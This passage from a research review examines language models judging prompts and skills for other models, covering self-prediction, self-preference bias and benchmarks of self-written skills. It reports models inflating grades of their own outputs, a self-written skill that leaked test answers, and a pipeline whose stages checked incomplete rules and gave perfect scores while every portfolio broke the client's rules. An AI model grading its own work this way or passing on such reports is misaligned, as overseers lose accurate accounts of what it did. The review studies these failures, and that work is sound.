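Re-scoring the answers with different graders doesn't remove the circularity of using one standard for both the duels and the final grading. Wu and colleagues designed the criteria for the duels to match the final grading, so if both reward fuller answers than users want, changing the grader won't reveal it. All five graders also compared the answers with the same reference answers, so some agreement between them was likely. The re-scoring doesn't show that these models would have chosen the same prompts during the search, when the judge had no reference answers.

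In a small human check, Wu and colleagues picked 20 questions on which Llama had given the two systems' answers different scores, and asked ten graduate students which answer they preferred, without saying which system each came from. On average, 87% of the students agreed with Llama. The students used the same four criteria as Llama, so this result is also stronger evidence that Llama applied the criteria well than that the criteria are good.

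SPO's results on open-ended writing have a weaker safeguard because GPT-4o-mini chose the prompts and GPT-4o, a model from the same company, compared the final outputs. Creative writing also has no reference answers to check the outputs against.

### What comparing outputs costs

Suppose a user has five candidate instructions and 25 sample questions, and wants to compare every pair:

| Method | Runs of the target model | Judge calls | Known answers needed |
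|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only judging | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output-based judging | 125 | 250 | 0 |
| Measuring with an answer key | 125 | 0 | 25 |

Output-based judging needs far more computation than text-only judging. It also needs more than measuring, because it requires the same runs plus the judge's calls, but it saves the work of finding the right answers. If those answers already exist and a program can check them, there is little reason to use a judge.

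Systems that search for new prompts need more model calls. Ten rounds of SPO take about 80 calls. The Prompt Duel Optimizer's full search takes 750 verdicts and up to 1,500 answers, though it can reuse answers when the same prompt and question recur. On MS MARCO, Wu and colleagues stopped their search after ten rounds, which took three to four minutes. Twenty rounds of SPO took six to seven and a half minutes.

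A strong judge costs more per call, but the system needs it only during the search. Wu and colleagues suggest using an expensive model to find a prompt that a cheaper model then uses many times.

A few labelled examples can be worth more than many unlabelled ones, but five may be too few. On the pronoun task, Singhal and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without the answers:

| Questions shown to the judge | Better prompt chosen, with answers | Better prompt chosen, without answers |
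|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 63% | 51% |
| 15 | 76% | 49% |
| 30 | 89% | 42% |
| 50 | 90% | 45% |

Labels help less on tasks where the judge is reliable. By the calculation above, 25 labelled questions on Geometric are worth at least 46 unlabelled ones with Claude as the judge, and more than 770 with Llama.

For agents, the runs are likely to take most of the time. Trying five skills on 25 spreadsheet tasks of 20 minutes each would take about 42 hours of agent time before the judge could compare any outputs. A user with only one workbook to fix could have the model edit it once with each skill and have the judge compare the finished workbooks, but the user could then keep the best workbook and would no longer need to choose a skill.

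## Tests of whether a model judges better for itself than for another model

A copy of the target model might be the best judge of what will help it, because the two share weights and so know the same facts and tend to make the same mistakes. But the judge also has to recognise their shared tendencies. GPT-5.4, for example, tends to write spreadsheet formulas that nothing will calculate, and a judge with the same weights may not be able to recognise this tendency when it reads a passage about formulas.

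Testing this idea requires holding the target model fixed and varying the judge. A model that predicts its own needs fairly well may have no special insight, since another model might predict them equally well from general knowledge. A single comparison can also mislead, because a stronger judge may do better for every target. If two models, A and B, each judge for both, an experimenter can average each model's lead on itself:

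own-model advantage = ½ × [(A judging for A − B judging for A) + (B judging for B − A judging for B)]

Suppose A is right 70% of the time about itself and 75% about B, while B is right 55% of the time about A and 60% about itself. A is the better judge of both models by 15 points, so the two terms are +15 and −15 and the own-model advantage is zero.

The experiments closest to this design used retrieved passages, edited prompts and short questions. None used skills, so they are only indirect evidence about skills.

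### Choosing passages for oneself

*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from six datasets, including Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. A search system supplied 20 passages per question. A passage's utility was how much it raised the model's accuracy compared with answering alone. The models answered without randomness and each answer was scored right or wrong, so a passage counted as useful only if the model failed without it and succeeded with it.

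The study compared two ways of making a list of passages. A measured list contained every passage with positive utility for a given model. For a chosen list, the model read the question and all 20 passages and picked the ones it considered useful. Each model then answered the questions from every model's lists. Averaged over the six datasets, the accuracies for two of the models were:

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B answers | Qwen3-8B answers |
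|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| Chosen by Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| Chosen by Qwen3-32B | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| Measured to help Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 48.8% |
| Measured to help Qwen3-8B | 62.8% | 73.3% |
| Measured to help Qwen3-32B | 62.1% | 59.5% |

For Llama and Qwen3-8B, the own-model advantage is 17.6 points with the measured lists and −0.2 points with the chosen lists. Which passages help depends heavily on the model, but neither model picked the ones that suited it in particular.

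The 17.6 points overstate what even an excellent judge could gain, because the study used the answer key to make the measured lists and then scored them on the same questions. The lists also reflect whether a model needed help. If Llama can answer a question from memory, its measured list for that question is empty, so Qwen3-8B gets no help from borrowing it. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 36% of the questions from memory and Qwen3-8B answered 25%, so on at least 11% of them Qwen3-8B needed help and Llama's list offered none. The difference between the models may come more from what they already know than from how they read a passage.

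A stronger judge helped a little. Llama scored 1.7 points higher with Qwen3-32B's choices than with its own, while the two smaller Qwen models gained less than half a point. Qwen3-8B did best with its own choices on two of the six datasets, although the paper's introduction describes the benefit of a stronger judge as universal.

The study also scored each model's choices directly against its measured list of useful passages, using a benchmark called SpecUBench. The score, F1, combines the share of chosen passages that were useful with the share of useful passages that the model chose. If two passages are useful and the model picks six, including both, its F1 is 50%. With the best method, the four models scored between 49.8% and 54.1%.

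Those scores leave out questions for which no passage was useful. On such questions, every method tended to choose too many passages, even though the prompt said that useful information should be new and "not part of your pre-existing knowledge". On questions that Llama had answered correctly alone, adding the passages it chose for itself lowered its accuracy to 86% on Natural Questions and 62% on 2WikiQA, whose questions often combine facts from several articles. Some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses. Still, even when asked explicitly about its own needs, the model often added text that it did not need.

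### What a provisional answer adds

A judge can first draft an answer from all 20 passages, then choose passages by checking each one against the draft. Without a draft, it has to decide whether a passage would be useful for an answer it has not worked out.

Drafting raised F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points for three of the models when they saw all the passages together, and made no difference for Qwen3-32B. It helped more when the models judged passages one at a time, raising F1 by 1.5 to 5.7 points. A judge that sees the whole list can compare passages, so a draft may help it less.

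Drafting an answer moves the model slightly from judging text alone towards judging outputs. But a draft based on all 20 passages doesn't show what the model would have answered without them. A second draft, written from memory alone, would test more directly whether the model needs the passages, especially if the two drafts disagreed.

The study also ranked passages using signals from inside the target model, which a different model would not have. Ranking by how much attention the model gave each passage while answering worked worse than keeping the search system's order, for both models tested. Ranking by how probable each passage made the drafted answer scored 61 to 64 on a 100-point measure of how near the top the useful passages came, compared with 51 to 52 for the search order. Asking the models to rank the passages, with a draft answer in view, scored 60 to 65, so using the target's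 own probabilities was not clearly better than asking it.

### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

Deciding whether to add instructions involves predicting how the target model will respond to a changed prompt. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested such predictions directly. One of their nine tasks works like this:

1. The model answers the original prompt several times and an edited version several times.
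2. If the most common answer differs between the two versions, the edit changed the model's answer.
3. In a separate conversation, the model sees both prompts and predicts whether its answer would change.

Raw accuracy can be misleading. If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract a dummy predictor's score from the model's score. The dummy predictor ignores the particular example and always gives the model's most common result for yes-or-no questions, or the average for numerical predictions. The difference is the model's skill, and a skill of zero means the model did no better than the dummy predictor.

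In one example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The edit added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound less than the problem implies. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both had predicted they would ignore the note and answer 623. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was right, switching to 622 only three times.

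Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on another problem, whose prompt told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored that instruction in all five attempts, but when asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it picked the instruction to give a smaller number. The request for an answer in hours mattered most, because without it the model usually answered in minutes.

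The researchers selected these failures, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes. But they do suggest two ways a judge could misjudge supplemental instructions for a copy of itself. It could assume that the copy will reject plainly wrong advice, or that it will follow explicit instructions.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at +0.147 across the nine tasks. The scale nominally runs to +1, but a model can reach that only where the dummy predictor scores zero. If the dummy is right 95% of the time, the highest possible skill is 0.05.

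For three smaller models, Zeng and colleagues also publish the skill on each task before and after training on a mixture of such questions. On two tasks the dummy does score zero, because the model has to write something: its full output, or an edit that would change its answer. Averaging the other seven tasks separately changes the picture:

| Model | All nine tasks, before and after | The seven other tasks, before and after | "Would this edit change your answer?", before and after |
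|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007, +0.092 | −0.104, 0.000 | −0.107, −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108, +0.120 | −0.013, −0.002 | −0.068, −0.089 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080, +0.127 | −0.027, −0.001 | +0.082, −0.027 |

Training improved all three models overall, but on the seven tasks where the dummy is competitive, they only matched it. On the question closest to judging instructions, two of the three got worse.

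A low skill score does not prove that a model has no information about the particular edit. The dummy baseline uses the actual rate at which the model's answers change, which the model isn't given. A model could therefore rank edits sensibly by their likely effect and still score below zero because it predicted too many changes. Answers in the wrong format also count as failures. Better formatting accounted for 62% of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement in raw score and 55% of Llama's, but only 12% for Qwen3-8B, which improved least.

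Among these trained models, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted itself better than the other did. In predicting Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.129 and GPT-OSS-20B had 0.067. In predicting GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-20B had a skill of 0.125 and Qwen3-8B had 0.085. The own-model advantage averaged 0.051 across the two.

The paper labels that second comparison as a test of one question, how likely an edit is to change the answer. However, the two own-model figures are identical to the models' averages over all nine tasks. If the comparison covers all nine, some of the advantage may come from predicting the full output, which a copy of the model can do by writing the answer it would normally give. That is easier than judging a skill for a long task.

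### Using self-reports to improve a prompt

A model's account of itself might still help someone else to write instructions for it. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues tested this with a model that rated chatbot responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Its rubric was bad on purpose. Whatever the quality, the criteria described a helpful response, and some of them conflicted. Claude Opus 4.6 revised the rubric over five rounds, using one of two kinds of feedback:

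- **Results:** the ratings the model gave to ten responses, with the correct ratings.
- **Self-report:** the model's explanation of how it had reached its ratings and where it went wrong.

The researchers then compared the model's ratings of 75 other responses with people's ratings. For every model without self-prediction training, including three Claude models, the results led to better rubrics than the self-reports did. The self-reports described conflicts in the rubric that were not causing the model's errors, so Opus's changes did not address the actual causes.

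The researchers trained 13 versions of each of three open models. On average across the 13 versions, self-reports did better than results for GPT-OSS-20B only. The best version of each model did better with self-reports, which made training seem to reverse the earlier finding, but the researchers defined "best" as the version on which self-reports had the largest lead over results. Picking the largest of 13 leads would tend to favour self-reports even if training had no effect.

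One published run shows why a lead for self-reports need not mean a better rubric. It concerned verbosity, and the figures are average squared errors, so lower is better:

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Rubric revised from results | Rubric revised from self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Trained to predict its own output | 2.800 | 0.613 |

After training, self-reports worked better than revising from results, mainly because revising from results worked poorly. The untrained model with ordinary results still had the lowest error of the four. Zeng and colleagues describe the effects as small and dependent on the setting, and treat the self-reports as a source of hypotheses to check.

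### Where a copy does have an advantage

The best evidence for an own-model advantage comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict features of very short answers. A typical prompt gives a list of countries and asks what the second character of the model's next word would be. Other questions ask whether the next number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

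Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. The other models therefore had the same kind of record to learn from. On new datasets, the accuracies were:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
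|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, by about 15 percentage points. A difference in general ability can't explain this, because the advantage appears in both directions. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

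A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would have written as it processes the question, then extracting the second character or the choice. They didn't observe this inside the model, but it would explain why the advantage disappeared for longer outputs. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response.

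The advantage was also absent in the experiment most like judging supplemental text, in which models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway an answer. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 76.5% accuracy. Both were well above the 50% baseline. Perhaps the effect of a hint depends on features that any capable model can detect, such as how hard the question is.

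A skill for the Data sheet task affects a long series of decisions about files, formulas and checks, and the target model makes each one after seeing the result of the last. If self-simulation works only for a word or two, the judge can't use it to predict how that series ends. The judge could reason in writing and attempt the task first, but it would then be running the target model, which text-only judging is supposed to avoid.

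### Predicting success without instructions

Judging whether a model needs supplemental instructions partly means predicting how it would do without them. If a judge could tell which tasks its copy would fail alone, it could at least avoid adding instructions to the tasks its copy would pass.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models to predict three aspects of their own behaviour. In the most relevant test, they gave a model four exam questions with their answers and asked it to order the questions from easiest to hardest for itself. They then compared this order with the model's results when it tried each question. Questions it answered correctly counted as easier than those it got wrong, and among the correctly answered questions, those with shorter answers counted as easier.

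Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, and their non-reasoning counterparts averaged 68.7%. These figures are weaker evidence about need than they seem, because the reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so most pairs probably contained two right answers. With two right answers, the test measured whether a model could predict which would be longer.

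In another test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word, and in a separate conversation it predicted which words from another list it had included. The best model was right 63% of the time, but most of the words on the second list were not among the five, so answering "no" every time would also have scored above 50%. The third test asked models to predict whether they would answer around 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Average accuracy was highest on this test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly every model erred mostly by predicting that it would not answer requests that it then answered.

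More capable models were not reliably better at these self-predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50% across the three tests, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. Ezra and colleagues did not have models predict one another, so even the better scores are not evidence that a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on.

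Overconfidence can lead a model to reject a skill that would help it on balance. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of certain tasks alone and at 70% with a skill, but predicts 90% and 95%. It expects a gain of 5 points when the real gain is 30, because its estimate for working alone leaves room for a gain of at most 10. If loading the skill has a drawback, the model may reasonably decide not to load it. Barkan and colleagues found this pattern when models chose which tasks to attempt. The choices were roughly rational given the models' estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic.

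Models that judge for themselves can add too much text as well as too little. In the passage study, they added text to questions they could already answer. A judge can overestimate its own ability, the value of a text, or both.

### Report cards and the choice of judge

Seeing its past results can help a model correct some of these errors. Barkan and colleagues let models experience failures earlier in the same conversation before the models decided whether to attempt more tasks. Some, but not all, became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions.

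In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) gave models a written summary instead. Eleven models, from 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, predicted how a judge would grade their answers before writing them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university subjects.

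Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than guessing, while reasoning models often did better. The researchers then added a report card to the prompt, giving the model's most common grade on each of the five datasets. This improved prediction accuracy by up to 55% on average across the datasets. The report card helped small models and models without long reasoning the most, but it often failed to help with scientific programming. Training a model to predict its grades similarly improved accuracy, by up to 52% on average.

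A model can use a report card to predict its own grades without any insight into itself. The cards summarised grades on the same datasets that supplied the test questions, so a model needed only to recognise the type of question and repeat the usual grade. The dummy predictor in the self-modeling benchmark works the same way. If a model's mathematics answers are bad 90% of the time and its card rates its mathematics as bad, it can predict "bad" for every mathematics question and be right 90% of the time, even if it can't tell which problems it will solve. Any other model could make the same predictions from the card.

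The source of the improvement therefore matters when choosing a judge. There is little reason to expect another copy of gpt-5.4-mini to be the best judge for gpt-5.4-mini, which did worse with the xlsx skill. The own-model advantage exists for very short outputs after thousands of training examples. It was about zero for choosing passages, where models had no such training, and absent for predicting the effect of hints, even with training. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of models' answers about themselves and about AI agents in general supports the same conclusion.

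A stronger model is a better default judge, though how much it helps depends on the task. The benefit was small for judging passages and larger when the judge had to work out which of two answers was right, as when Claude found better prompts for Llama on the Geometric task than Llama found for itself. Neither case suggests that the stronger model understood the target's particular weaknesses, since it may just have been better at the task.

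Measured results for the target model would supply that missing information most directly. The cards that Ashley and colleagues used show how well a model does alone, which helps a judge assess need but not applicability. A more useful card for choosing instructions would also record past net gains, such as "xlsx skill, gpt-5.4-mini: −8.5 points on 200 spreadsheet tasks". Any judge with that entry in its prompt would have good evidence against adding the skill. For a new skill, the card could list results only for similar skills, and the judge would have to decide how far those results apply to the new one. None of these studies tested whether models can make that judgment.

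## Tests of self-preference and of one model writing, judging and grading

Sometimes the model that judges instructions also wrote some of them, and sometimes it also grades the finished work. Either overlap alone can make a gain appear where there is none.

In the first loop, the judge wrote some of the candidates. Suppose a model rewrites a spreadsheet skill, and the target model gets 60 of 100 workbooks right with either version, so the rewrite didn't help. The model that wrote the rewrite then reads both versions alongside each of the 100 tasks and says which would help more. If it favours its own phrasing and picks the rewrite 70 times, the developer sees a 70% win rate.

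In the second loop, the judge also grades the results, whether or not it wrote any of the skills. Suppose a person wrote two skills, and each leads to 60 correct workbooks out of 100. With the second skill, the 40 wrong workbooks contain neat formulas that will never be calculated, and the judge passes half of them. It reports 60% for the first skill and 80% for the second, so its grades confirm its choice of the second.

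A judge with no reason to favor the wording would fix the first example, but not the second if it also treated the formulas as correct.

### Why a raw preference proves little

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own text over another model's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew attention to the problem with tests on news summaries. The models could recognise their own summaries and tended to favour them, and the preference grew stronger as recognition improved.

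But a judge that picks its own summaries 70% of the time may be right, if they are better 70% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge with "gold" labels, which were the majority view of three models that had written neither answer. Their measure is

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers.

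Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when it judged them against those of Llama-3.1-70B. It preferred its own 52.3% of the time, but they were better 54.5% of the time according to the gold labels. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and the difference between the two judges suggests a slight bias in one or both models.

The gold labels agreed only moderately with human annotators. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed 74% of the time, while two unrelated sets of labels with the same win rates would agree about 54% of the time.

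A bigger problem is that a judge can score badly on this measure without favouring either model's answers. Suppose a very small model judges its own answers against a very large model's, and the gold labels prefer the small model's answers 8% of the time. If the small model can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random, it will choose its own 50% of the time, and its measured self-preference will be 42 points. Chen and colleagues reported 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested, against the same Llama model.

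### How much remains after allowing for mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favouritism from plain error as follows:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's.
2. Measure how much of its vote the judge gives to its own bad answer.
3. Replace that answer with a third model's bad answer to the same question, and measure again.
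4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

A judge that is merely confused should vote for both bad answers equally often, which gives a difference of zero.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Llama-3.3-70B gave 65.4% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 42% to other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 23.3 points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave 32.9% of its vote to its own wrong answers, 4.7 points less than it gave to other models' wrong answers.

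Across 37,448 comparisons, judge error accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. After correction for this error, about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Judges varied widely, with some showing self-preference below zero and others keeping a bias of 20 points or more.

The correction also changes which judges look risky. By Chen and colleagues' measure, self-preference fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 for the 14B version, and they recommended larger judges. With the new control, on a set of general requests, the 0.5B model had no self-preference (−0.2 points) and the 14B model had 9.2 points. Both results can be true because the larger model makes fewer mistakes overall, but authorship affects its vote more when its own answer is the worse one. A large model is still usually the better judge, except perhaps when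 it wrote one of the candidates.

Roytburg and colleagues also reran the 2024 summary experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer showed self-preference. Both voted for their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. An unbiased judge should show a difference near zero, so the other models' summaries may have been better than the ones they replaced. Matching quality is easier in mathematics, where two wrong answers are equally wrong, than in summaries, where a losing text can be nearly as good as the winner. The rerun removes that experiment's evidence of bias, but it is weak evidence that the models were unbiased.

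### Precise criteria do not remove the bias

If vague questions leave room for favouritism, a list of exact criteria might remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 judges and criteria that a program can check. The criteria included writing rules, such as "no commas", and tests that a piece of code should pass. The judges marked whether each output met each criterion.

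The measure was how often a judge passed a criterion that the output in fact failed. The researchers divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the writing rules, 11 of the 12 judges were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Code produced larger effects:

| Judge | Accuracy on code tests | Self-preference ratio |
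|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is high partly because GPT-5 makes few mistakes about other models' code. If it wrongly passed 1% of the tests that their code failed, a ratio of 20 would mean that it wrongly passed 20% of the tests that its own code failed. When Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs that were about equally hard to judge and compared them within each group, the effect mostly remained, although the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups.

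A model may overrate its own code even if it has no preference for familiar writing. Its code often fails because it misinterpreted the problem, and the same misinterpretation can lead it to judge the code correct. Sorting outputs by how hard they are for judges in general wouldn't remove this effect, because the error is specific to one model. For someone choosing instructions, an error shared by writer and judge is as harmful as favouritism. A model may put a false claim about a file format in a skill, then repeat the error when it judges the skill and approve it.

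Some judges also favored themselves when the criteria were subjective. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria, Gemma-3-4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 relative to its scoring of other models, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The two Llama judges did not favor themselves. The reference grades were the majority vote of five models, so these figures are less certain than those for code. Criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy.

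Self-preference was clearly worse when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked criteria one output at a time. Direct comparison did better than separate ratings when judges chose among prompts, but checking each candidate separately against the same criteria may be safer if the judge wrote one of them.

### Steering the judge and changing the style

Two groups have tried to reduce the bias itself. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed a judge's internal activity while it read. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activity when it voted fairly and when it wrongly favoured its own summaries, and used the contrast to construct a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the activity during later votes.

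Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the votes in which the judge had wrongly chosen its own summary, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which its own summary was better. Always voting for the other model would reverse all the votes of both kinds, and two of the three vectors came close to that. Fine-tuning the judge was more selective, reversing 49% of the unjustified votes and 11% of the justified ones. Reminding the judge about self-preference in its prompt reversed none of the unjustified votes.

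Changing the text looks more practical. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. Self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. These figures are differences from gold labels, so part of the improvement may come from better judging in general.

The same treatment would be easy to apply to skills. A neutral model could rewrite all the candidates in one style for the judge, and the target model would still receive the winner's original text. A change of style can't remove a false belief that the judge shares with the author.

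### From answers to instructions

Most of this research concerns answers, such as summaries, translations, code and medical advice. Unlike an answer, a skill is good only if it helps another instance do better. Judges may therefore be less certain about skills, which would leave more room for error and favouritism, though how much more is unknown.

The experiment in which GPT-5.4 judged pairs of skills, some of them its own, comes closer to testing self-preference. But it had only one judge, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own skills or whether any model would have made the same choices.

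The January 2026 method could settle this. An experimenter would take pairs in which the judge's own skill had the lower net gain and measure how often the judge still picked it, then substitute another writer's skill with the same net gain and repeat the measurement. Doing this with each writer as the judge would separate a judge's preference for its own skills from a preference that all the judges share. Huang and colleagues have already measured the gains needed for this test, for five writers and six target models.

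### When a model writes its own skills

Another way to test a model's judgement about instructions is to let it decide what a skill should contain, then measure whether the skill helps. This combines judging with writing, so a poor result doesn't show whether the judging or the writing was at fault. But the grading can be independent of the model.

*SkillsBench* grades all its tasks with fixed programs. In its current version, one agent session reads the task and writes skills for it, using Anthropic's skill-creator as a guide, with orders not to solve the task. A new session then does the task with those skills installed. The pass rates were:

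| Skills installed | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Some trials with self-written skills are missing. If they were counted as failures, they account for at most about one point of the loss for the first two models and three points for Gemini.

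In the benchmark's February 2026 version, the loss was much smaller, averaging 1.3 points over five models. The models and many of the tasks have changed since then, and so has the procedure. In February, the agent wrote notes from its own knowledge and went straight on to the task, so it couldn't overlook them.

To explain the losses, the researchers read the records of selected runs, mostly ones with extreme results:

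- **Unopened skills.** In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 runs never listed, read or mentioned the self-written skills.
- **Lost working time.** In Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared one trial. On a task about exporting 3D models, the writer produced a correct export but put it in a temporary folder, because it had orders not to solve the task. The trial ended before the solver produced anything.
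- **Confident mistakes.** For a task about weighing a scanned object, the writer stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script with the conversion built in. Both solver runs used the script without checking, and the mass was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against exactly that assumption.
- **Leaked answers.** The clearest success was a skill for repairing a web page. It named the faulty components and listed every page element that the tests would check, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

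In the scanned object case, one instance accepted what another had written, which is the kind of shared mistake described above. The example is imperfect because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too.

The first finding makes the losses in Codex and Gemini CLI harder to explain. An unopened skill should leave the score about the same, not lower it by 11 points. Either the solvers opened the skills more often in the unaudited runs, or something else differed between the two sets of runs. The 8-to-11-point losses are therefore poor estimates of how bad self-written advice is.

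The gains from curated skills also overstate how much skills help on tasks in general, because reviewers accept a task only if it is much easier with its skills than without. They check this by running agents both ways. The curated skills with the largest gains also tended to include details that the tests check, such as the exact file format. A model that writes skills without seeing any test results has to guess which details matter.

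### The finance study

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) reports a similar comparison on investment tasks such as building a portfolio or finding breaches of a client's rules. Programs graded the answers from 0 to 1. Across eight models, the average was 0.366 without skills and 0.371 with self-written ones, a difference of 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.011), so there was no clear effect. Curated skills raised the average by 0.162. Having the models write their own skills roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

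That comparison favours the curated skills, because they came with tested programs for the calculations and the self-written ones did not. The researchers therefore also tested the parts separately:

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 |
| Self-written documents | 0.371 |
| Human-written documents only | 0.422 |
| Tools only | 0.561 |
| Human-written documents and tools | 0.528 |

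Most of the curated gain came from the tools. The human-written documents alone added 0.056, which is the fairer standard for self-written ones. In a smaller follow-up with four models, the researchers removed a limit on how much of a document the agent received. Self-written documents then raised the score by 0.039 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.064), though human-written ones still beat them by 0.066. The null result in the main experiment may therefore be due partly to the length limit and partly to making each agent write and work within the same 12 turns.

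Circularity also affected the human-written skills, because the benchmark's developers wrote both the documents and the grading programs. On one task, the grader accepted only four exact labels for types of risk, which the document listed. The average on that task rose from 0.023 to 0.382 with the document alone. When Bek and colleagues corrected this and two other grading problems, the gain from curated skills on the task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 for the six models that ran reliably, so most of the original gain had come from knowing what the grader would accept.

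The study also contains a good example of the second loop. In it, gpt-4.1 carried out nine stages of managing a portfolio, the first of which was to write the client's rules in a structured form. The next program didn't fully recognise that form, so several limits were dropped without warning. The later stages checked the portfolio against the incomplete rules and found nothing wrong, and every monitoring stage had a perfect score. Only a final check against the client's original rules revealed that all 33 portfolios broke them. The test used one model and one set of rules, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

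### Skill∞ and the value of feedback

In October 2026, a model's own skills did better than human-curated ones. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, improve a skill for each of 83 tasks from SkillsBench. The skill starts as a generic template, and the system then repeats these steps:

1. The target model attempts training tasks with the current skill, and programs grade the attempts.
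2. A second instance, the meta agent, reads the full records of those attempts, along with the tests and the reference solutions, and works out what went wrong.
3. It writes one or two new versions, and states for each what result would prove the change wrong.
4. Programs score the new versions on a validation set.
5. Another instance, which hasn't seen the meta agent's reasoning, rejects any version that changes nothing important, that the target never loads, or that is unusable.
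6. The meta agent picks a version to keep, and decides whether to continue.

The system may write at most four new versions of each skill. Beforehand, it also used the same steps to improve the instructions that the meta agent follows. The pass rates on the test trials were:

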